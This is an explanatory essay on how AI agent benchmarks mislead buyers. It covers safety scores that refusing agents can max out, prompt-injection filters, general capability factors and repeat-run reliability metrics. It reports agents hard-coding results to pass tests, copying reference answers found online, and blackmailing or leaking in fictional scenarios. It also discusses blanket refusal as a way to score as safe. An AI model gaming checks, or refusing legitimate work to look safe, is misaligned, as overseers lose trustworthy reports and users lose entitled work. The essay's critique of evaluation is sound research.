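Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues classified, 24 measure safety alone, so an agent that refuses every request can get a perfect score on them. Another 12 report usefulness separately, three combine safety and usefulness in one figure, and one tests specifically for excessive refusal. The count of 24 may be slightly high, because it includes AgentHarm, which also has harmless versions of its tasks. But a buyer who sees only the headline AgentHarm score doesn't learn how the agent did on the harmless versions.

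A security filter can improve an agent's safety score while sharply reducing the number of tasks the agent completes, and the safety score alone does not show that loss. *CT0* (2026) tested agents on 64 attacked AgentDojo episodes with and without a filter that blocks fixed patterns of text. The filter stopped every attack, but it also cut the number of episodes in which the agent finished the user's task from 42 to 18. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. But when *AutoDojo* generated new attacks against the filtered agent, 8.2% of them succeeded.

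A poorly chosen scoring formula can reward indiscriminate caution even when a test includes harmless cases. R-Judge's main metric, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model identifies. A model that calls every record unsafe identifies all the unsafe ones, and 52.7% of its verdicts are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1), or about 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models they scored on R-Judge had a lower F1 than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

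### Safety through inability

An agent can also get a good safety score because it isn't capable enough to do harm. AgentHarm's main score counts a failed attempt as safe, which may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B came first despite having one of the lowest scores of the 18 models on a test of graduate-level science questions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) gives a clearer case from a set of tasks involving legal work, where planted instructions succeeded 30.9% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B and 58.1% against GPT-5.4. GPT-OSS-120B, the weaker model, had the better score because it could handle less text at once and missed some of the instructions. They succeeded only 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, which is far more capable than GPT-OSS-120B. A low rate can therefore come from either limited capability or real resistance, and the rate alone does not distinguish the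 two.

Greater capability can also raise safety scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score and with the computing power used in training. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, including measures of truthfulness and of resistance to fixed attacks. Measures of bias and of resistance to attacks that adapt to the model were only weakly related to capability. More capable models did worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on the potential to help with weapons. The title refers to the danger that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

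Later tests on agents support part of this. Wang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge exam tended to have better overall accuracy on R-Judge (a correlation of +0.71), as one might expect of a test that involves reading and judging. But among their original 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail or leak in the fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety). When they extended the test to 40 models, this correlation shrank to −0.16, so the apparent harm from capability may be specific to the models they chose first.

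Vulnerability to prompt injection also has no simple relationship with capability. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weak ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the reverse among Anthropic's models in a large public competition. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable. Yet attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which had similar scores on graduate-level science questions, succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time. Capability therefore affects safety scores, but the direction depends on the test and on how the developer trained the model, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the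 safety of models that are equally useful on harmless tasks, which would at least prevent an agent from looking safe because it is incompetent.

The same issue can arise when an evaluator judges a model as a whole. Suppose the evaluator concludes that a model is unlikely to cause serious harm, mainly because it is not yet capable enough. That conclusion may be correct, but a buyer can infer little from it about the next, more capable model, even if the developer trains that model in the same way.

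## The case for a single number

Safety benchmarks often rank the same models in different orders, but capability benchmarks mostly rank them similarly. A model that answers graduate-level science questions well is usually also good at coding, reading long documents and using tools. This is the best argument for judging agents by one number, because a score can then give some indication of how an agent will perform on tasks that nobody tested. For example, tests without invoices could still give the firm with the accounts inbox some idea of how well an agent would handle them.

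### From correlations to a first component

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (exactly in step). Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on a coding test and 50, 55 and 75 on a science test. Both tests have an average score of 60, so the models' differences from the average are −20, 0 and 20 on coding and −10, −5 and 15 on science. Multiplying each model's two differences together and adding the three products gives 500. The squared differences add up to 800 for coding and 350 for science, so the correlation is 500 / √(800 × 350), or about 0.94.

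Twelve tests have 66 such correlations, which principal component analysis can condense. The analyst first rescales each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, which makes the total variance 12. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most between models, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. If this component accounts for most of the total variance, a model's value on it is enough to reconstruct most of the model's twelve scores fairly well.

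In the simplest case, every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r. The best weights are then equal, and for p tests the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

Twelve unrelated tests would give 1/12, or 8%. With an average correlation of 0.79, the share is (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%.

The figure of 0.79 comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed a snapshot of Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The snapshot had enough scores for 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The main findings rest on only the 96 configurations that had results on all twelve benchmarks. All 66 correlations between pairs of benchmarks were positive. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, slightly less than 81% because Zhu calculated it from ordinary correlations, while 0.79 is an average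 of rank correlations.

That share is high even for human intelligence testing, where the psychologist Charles Spearman first described the pattern in 1904. A first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

### From components to factors

A principal component summarises all the variation in the scores, including luck and the quirks of individual tests. Factor analysis tries to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. With one factor, the model for a rescaled test score z is

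z = λg + e

Here g is the general factor, λ is the test's loading (how strongly it depends on g), and e is everything specific to that test. If g is all that two tests have in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst finds the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations. If the coding tests correlate with one another more strongly than their loadings imply, a second factor for coding may be needed.

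Adding factors always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it has more variance than the corresponding component usually has in random data of the same size. The first component had a variance of 9.53, above its cut-off of 1.79. The second had 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57, so the rule kept only one.

A general factor does not have to be a single mechanism inside the models. Krakauer points out that psychologists have long disputed whether Spearman's factor causes good performance or only summarizes it. Test scores would correlate in the same way if the tests drew on overlapping skills, or if the models were trained on much the same text. A buyer who only wants to predict results does not have to settle that dispute, as long as the correlations hold for new tests.

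### Predicting a score nobody has seen

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid or agentic work: professional assignments, command-line tasks, tool use in conversation with a user, and banking procedures. The other eight test scientific knowledge, research coding, physics, long documents and instruction-following. If agentic work needed a separate ability, the economic benchmarks should have formed their own factor, but they did not under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. They did group together when Zhu extracted three factors, but the rule did not support using that many, and the estimates were imprecise.

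Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, for models left out of the fitting. The plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. Using three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error the average left. The three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the average did, so the gain is not evidence of an ability specific to paid work.

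The gain also depends on the prediction method. It appeared with two linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. With two decision-tree methods, which sort models into groups by thresholds, the average predicted better by a much larger margin (0.23 and 0.18). The tree methods were less accurate overall, so the linear result deserves more weight, but it is not decisive evidence against the single index. A more serious limitation is that the eleven remaining benchmarks always included three economic ones, so the test does not show how well academic benchmarks alone would predict agentic work.

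A larger study of individual questions also found that a short test can predict a model's accuracy on many tasks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They described each model by a general ability and three others. From a new model's answers to only 16 questions, each chosen based on its earlier answers, they could predict its accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error below seven percentage points. A version with only one ability did about as well when the test was a fixed set of up to about 32 questions, but the version with several abilities did better when the questions were adaptive. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the results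 would also apply to them.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

Unlike Zhu's analysis, the Epoch Capabilities Index can use models that have not taken every benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

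score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fitting program starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values.

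This links models that have no test in common. In an invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 2, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

- Model X took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. The first score puts its capability at 1.0. The second puts it half a unit below the hard test's difficulty, which must therefore be 1.5.
- Model Y took only the easy test and scored 73%, so its capability is 0.5.
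- Model Z took only the hard test and scored 50%, so its capability is 1.5.

Z is more capable than Y, even though Y has the higher percentage. The equation also predicts the missing scores, 12% for Y on the hard test and 95% for Z on the easy one. With real data, the program has to estimate the slopes as well, and many models link the tests as X does here.

Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index rescales these values to more convenient numbers.

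The equation reproduced the scores it was fitted to quite well, with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.81 for those of the 38 benchmarks with more than 40 results. In a more demanding test, its capability estimates predicted the logarithm of a model's time horizon with an R² of 0.85. The time horizon, a measure built separately by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When individual benchmarks were used to predict it instead, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 with enough data to compare. One mathematics benchmark reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

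The researchers also checked whether developers had tuned their models to the tests. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from benchmarks those developers leave out. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, so 0.12 units is less than three months of progress. An individual benchmark can still be badly contaminated, as SWE-bench Verified was, but the index does not depend on any one test.

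A common scale also lets researchers answer some questions that involve too many models for any single benchmark to cover. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to measure how far academic studies of AI lag behind the best available models, across 12,668 papers on medicine, law, education and other fields. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading model of the time, a wider gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

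### Old and new models in one table

On a leaderboard that mixes old and new models, even unrelated skills may appear correlated, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen, because both increase with age.

Zhu tested this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysing what was left over. The general factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. These shares come from the three-factor version, because a single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With only one configuration per model, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%.

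Krakauer made the same adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component fell from 90% of total variance to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks remained positively correlated. So the passage of time probably inflates the general factor, but a substantial factor remains after the adjustment.

The adjustment can also remove too much. Later models really are more capable, and a buyer deciding whether to replace last year's agent wants that improvement to count. But the adjusted figures are the better guide when choosing between two agents released in the same month.

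### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer's title refers to a more serious challenge, that the general factor may have been strong only for a time. He grouped models by release date and calculated the first component for each period, using four benchmarks that covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
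|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers first took the same approach, training larger models on more data, which improved every skill together, and then began to specialise. The last period includes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which he says excel more at problems that need a long search than at ones that need broad recall.

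The fall from 92% to 64% cannot support that account, because the 64% figure comes from four models on four benchmarks. With so few models, large correlations arise by chance. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average. So a share of 64% is not evidence that a general factor had weakened, or even that those four models had one. Krakauer says in an appendix that parallel analysis cannot be applied to this period, and he calls the result descriptive.

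His better comparison adds a benchmark of graduate-level science and uses seven models from each of the two middle periods. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. Release dates can explain little of this, since the models in each group came out within about a year of each other. But seven models is very few, and the older tests were becoming too easy. When most models score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are largely noise, and correlations fall even if no developer has specialised. Zhu's later data, with many more models and several harder tests, still have one dominant factor. Some specialisation since 2023 is plausible, but there is no good evidence that the general factor has collapsed.

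### Choosing between close rivals

A general factor can explain most of the variation in a large, mixed group of models and still help little in choosing between two good ones. In Zhu's data, the first component leaves 20.6% of the variance unexplained. Two models with the same value on it would typically differ by about 0.64 standard deviations on any one benchmark (the square root of 2 × 0.206). If scores on that benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap is nearly 10 points.

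Buyers usually choose from a shortlist, and models on a shortlist tend to have similar general scores. Suppose the shortlisted models' general scores have only a tenth of the variance of the whole group's, while their specific strengths vary as much as they do across the whole group. The first component would then account for only about 28% of the differences between the shortlisted models. The same data can therefore support using a single number to compare generations of models while weakening the case for using one to compare this month's leaders.

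Some of the leftover differences are systematic. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anthropic's models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability estimates predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some of Google's showed the reverse. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the answers of more than 4,000 models on an open leaderboard. Given a right answer and a wrong one, a statistical model with only a general factor assigned the right one a higher chance of success 90% of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Separate factors with no general one also reached 95%, but they left the correlations between benchmarks unexplained.

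A model that is strong overall can still have a large specific weakness. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, then gave ten recent models tests adapted from human neuropsychology. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when it also had a text description. People who could see their earlier moves scored 0.98. A high general score would not rule out such a weakness, so if many of the firm's invoices arrive as scans, it should test the agent on scans.

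### What the benchmarks leave out

A general factor summarises only the tests that went into it, and these collections contain very little about safe conduct. None of the 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests whether an agent resists planted instructions, keeps data private or stays within its permissions. One, Cybench, measures hacking skill, so a model that is better at breaking into systems gets a higher capability estimate. Zhu's twelve benchmarks come slightly closer, because one deducts marks for invented answers and the two tests of agents serving users require the outcome to comply with a stated policy.

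Adding safety benchmarks may not fix the single number, because the method relies on the tests agreeing. The safety benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared had an average correlation of only 0.22. If twelve tests agreed that weakly, their first component would account for only about 28% of the variance.

Adding safety tests to a capability index would not help much either, because a test whose scores do not rise with capability has little effect on the fitted index. In the equation above, such a test gets a slope near zero, so even a very good or very bad score on it would barely change a model's C. If more capable models did worse on the test, as *Safetywashing* found for sycophancy, the best-fitting slope could be negative, and bad behaviour would then raise a model's estimated capability. An evaluator could instead give safety a fixed weight in an average, but that weight would be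 a judgement about how much safety matters, which correlations between scores cannot determine.

The firm can reasonably use a capability index to rule out agents that are years behind and to guess how a new model will do on a capability test it has not been run on. If two candidates score within a few points of each other, the firm would learn more by trying both on a sample of its own invoices. The index gives the firm almost no basis for deciding whether to let either agent make payments.

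## Average success and dependable success

A capability index can help the firm estimate how often an agent will succeed. But the third premise, that an average also shows what the agent will do next time, is wrong because a success rate doesn't show which tasks the agent fails or whether it fails them every time.

### Two agents that score 80%

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, both score about 80% on a benchmark that runs every task once. A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while B has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries. If the evaluator runs each task five times, A solves 80% of the tasks on all five attempts, but B solves only about 33% (0.8^5) on all five.

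If the firm handles each invoice once and nobody checks the result, A and B will make the same number of mistakes on average. The difference between them matters when work repeats. If a supplier sends essentially the same invoice every month, A will handle it correctly every month or never, whereas B has a 93% chance of getting at least one of the year's twelve wrong. A's failures are also easier to manage, because one trial of each kind of invoice shows which kinds to give to a clerk. Such a trial wouldn't help with B, which is as likely to fail on one kind as another.

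B is the better agent where the firm can easily tell a good result from a bad one, for instance by running tests on a repaired script. With up to five attempts at each repair, B would produce a working one 99.97% of the time, while A would still fail on a fifth of the repairs. Retrying helps little with payments, because the money has gone by the time anyone notices the mistake.

### pass@k and pass^k

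Two measures capture this difference. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces the first to a 2021 paper on code generation and the second to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. For a task that the agent solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

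The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate. When k is 5, A scores 80% on both, while B scores 99.97% on pass@5 and 33% on pass^5.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. *WRIT* (2026) estimates pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). If an agent solves a task in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

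An agent's average success rate, a, limits its pass^k. The lowest possible value is a^k, if the agent is equally likely to solve every task, and the highest is a, if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others. B is the first case and A is the second. If a buyer knows only that an agent scores 80%, they can conclude only that it would succeed in all five attempts on between 33% and 80% of the tasks.

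Current agents differ greatly in how consistently they repeat their successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average success, at 58.3%, but second in pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, at 46.9%. Most of its successes therefore came on tasks it solved every time. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% in all 20 runs.

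These pass^20 figures are somewhat high. The calculation raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task solved in 19 of 20 runs still counts as 36% solved. GPT-5.2 has a reported pass^20 of 11.75%, but it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, in all 20 runs.

Coding agents show a similar gap over fewer attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. In *DMAIC-Bench*, agents decide whether to go ahead with an analysis, divert it or stop. On the cases that called for diverting, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right all three times. The failures recurred across attempts, so retrying would help little.

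### The Princeton reliability study

The most detailed study of dependable behaviour is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026). It takes four dimensions of reliability from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear reactors and other systems where failures are dangerous. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way in identical runs. Robustness is whether it copes with changes in wording, data formats and tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

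They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions they used from GAIA require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

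According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and endings like "latest census pls". Other runs added simulated tool failures or changed the names and formats of data fields. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules. All the metrics range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

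| Dimension | Metric | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Consistency | Trajectory | 1 − the average difference between pairs of runs, in the mix of actions and in their order |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on divided by the mean |
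| Robustness | Faults, environment, wording | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − the mean of (confidence − result)², with success as 1 and failure as 0 |
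| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − the average severity, counting only tasks with a broken rule |

Outcome consistency is 1 for agent A and (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, for agent B. An agent that fails every task every time also gets 1. A small number of runs inflates the score, because some tasks that the agent only sometimes completes will happen to have the same result every time. With five runs per task, B would score about 0.49 on average. An early version of the paper used a mistaken formula that gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result, so consistency figures quoted from that version are too low.

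### Steady outcomes and steady success

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy. They average consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score) to get an overall reliability score. On the study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. In late November 2026 the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it does not cover GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

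These scores are easier for a buyer to interpret as numbers of tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none, and the tracker's airline results can be sorted the same way. Those results fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, which is three runs for each of 26 tasks. Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives 79.5%. With three runs per task, the model's outcome consistency of 0.829 corresponds to exactly five tasks with mixed results.

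The table below applies this calculation to seven models. The underlying scores come from the tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from *Provider*, its page on Google's models.

| Model | Accuracy | Always solved, of 26 | Mixed results, of 26 | Calibration | Compliance | Overall reliability |
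|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 1–3 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 71.8% | 12–15 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 59.0% | 10–12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 12–13 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 82.1% | 18–19 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 18–19 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
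| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.8% | 19 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Calibration and compliance improved greatly from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, but the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five, which could easily be chance. Rabanser and colleagues report this pattern.

But the number of tasks the agent solved every time rose from at most three to at least 18. Most of Claude 3 Haiku's consistency came from failing the same tasks every time, which raises outcome consistency as much as solving them every time. The tracker's GAIA table, *Benchmark*, shows it with the lowest accuracy of the 15 agents, 12.9%, and tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. So agents have become much more dependable in the sense that matters most to the firm, even though their consistency score has hardly changed.

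GPT-5.5 also resembles A more than B on the airline tasks. An agent like B would have had mixed results on about 12 of the 26. GPT-5.5 was less consistent on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page lists its overall consistency there as 0.61, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks, and its GAIA accuracy as 62.8%.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.75 for overall consistency on the airline tasks and 0.70 on GAIA, compared with 0.74 and 0.72 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

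The set-up may hide some progress in consistency. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models do not offer that setting, so they ran at their defaults. Several of the newest models are reasoning models, and the extra randomness may have made them look less consistent than the older ones.

### How far reliability is separate from accuracy

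Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions as independent of raw capability, but their overall average depends on it. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it looks more predictable whenever it becomes more accurate. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, more than four-fifths of the rise in overall reliability on the airline tasks came from the Brier score. Robustness contributed nothing, because Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98 on it. The average therefore rises slowly partly because of how they built it, and the separate metrics are better evidence of reliability.

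Among those metrics, discrimination is the most useful to the firm, which wants the agent to flag the invoices it will probably get wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52. Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence was almost no help in predicting which tasks it would fail, even though its calibration score of 0.81 looks good. Calibration improved across model generations, but discrimination on GAIA stagnated and got worse in some recent models.

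Rewording a task can still lower an agent's accuracy. On GAIA, the ratio of accuracy with paraphrases to normal accuracy ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. It was 0.88 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32%. Even a ratio of 1 would not guarantee that an agent handles a reworded invoice the same way, because the ratio compares two averages. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, its ratio would still be 1.

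Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test seems to have been mild. The simulator triggered a fault in 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then tried to recover up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before passing any error to the agent. About 10% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would remain after three attempts, so roughly one call in fifty would return an error to the agent.

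### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because the worst violations are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would lose almost nothing from its average score. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a violation.

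The separate safety score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and the worst count as 1. For GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks, that is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96. An agent that commits one of the worst violations in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A buyer would need to see the severe cases to tell these agents apart. The most common violations in the airline tasks were wrong charges and refunds, which are similar to the mistakes the firm has most reason to fear.

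The group still publishes the average of the other three dimensions and ranks agents by it, but advises users to look at the metrics that matter for their purpose. This advice is necessary because agents with similar averages can differ widely on a single metric. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same overall reliability on the airline tasks, 0.70 and 0.72, but Claude 3 Haiku kept to the rules in 36% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86%.

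### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Some people argue that reliability needs no separate test because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that agents will stay well short of it because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. The argument is stronger than they allow, because an agent that averages 99% must have a pass^5 (the chance of succeeding on a task five times in a row) of at least 95%, and even at 95% the minimum is 77%. But at the 80% typical of the best agents in the study, the minimum is only 33%. These minimums also apply only to repeated runs of the same tasks, and an agent could still do much worse when someone rewords them.

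A second objection is that people sometimes want variety. A brainstorming assistant that gives the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful, and an agent that tries different approaches may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say users can give consistency less weight or leave it out. They also argue that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

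The study also acknowledges that its evidence is narrow. It covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a scaffold that retried failed steps or checked its own work might produce a different profile. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the safety of every run. Every agent scored at least 0.99 for safety on GAIA, so nearly all the evidence of improving safety comes from 26 airline tasks. The firm could learn more about its own case by running the agent several times on each of a sample of past invoices, with varied wording, and counting the invoices it handled correctly every time.

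## What is lost when results are combined into one number

The firm's fourth premise was that evaluators can add scores together, so that extra points for coding make up for a point lost on security. To produce an overall grade, evaluators turn each run into a pass or a fail, average the passes over each benchmark's tasks, and then average the benchmark scores. Each step discards information that nobody can recover from the final number.

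### From a run to a pass or a fail

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public comparison of agents, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The researchers then used language models to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for behaviour that the scores missed, and checked a sample of the findings by hand.

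A score of zero can stand for very different events. Web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying. The leak is hypothetical, but agents in the logs did book flights with the wrong card. Some zeros may not have been the agent's fault. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On one benchmark, where agents were instructed not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 lost marks because it sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the right information.

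Agents also passed tasks in different ways. In eight cases on one web benchmark, agents found the reference answers online, in a published dataset or a research paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents hard-coded plausible results so that their code would pass the tests. Eight cases would barely change a score, but a reader can't tell from the score whether an agent copied an answer or worked it out.

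Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, propose keeping the recorded score and reporting beside it whether anyone should believe it. They make four checks:

1. Run the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output and see whether it gives the same result.
2. Trace the values in the answer to commands the agent ran or material it read, to find any that it invented or copied.
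3. Compare the agent's claim of success with the new grade.
4. Run the task five times and see whether the score stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

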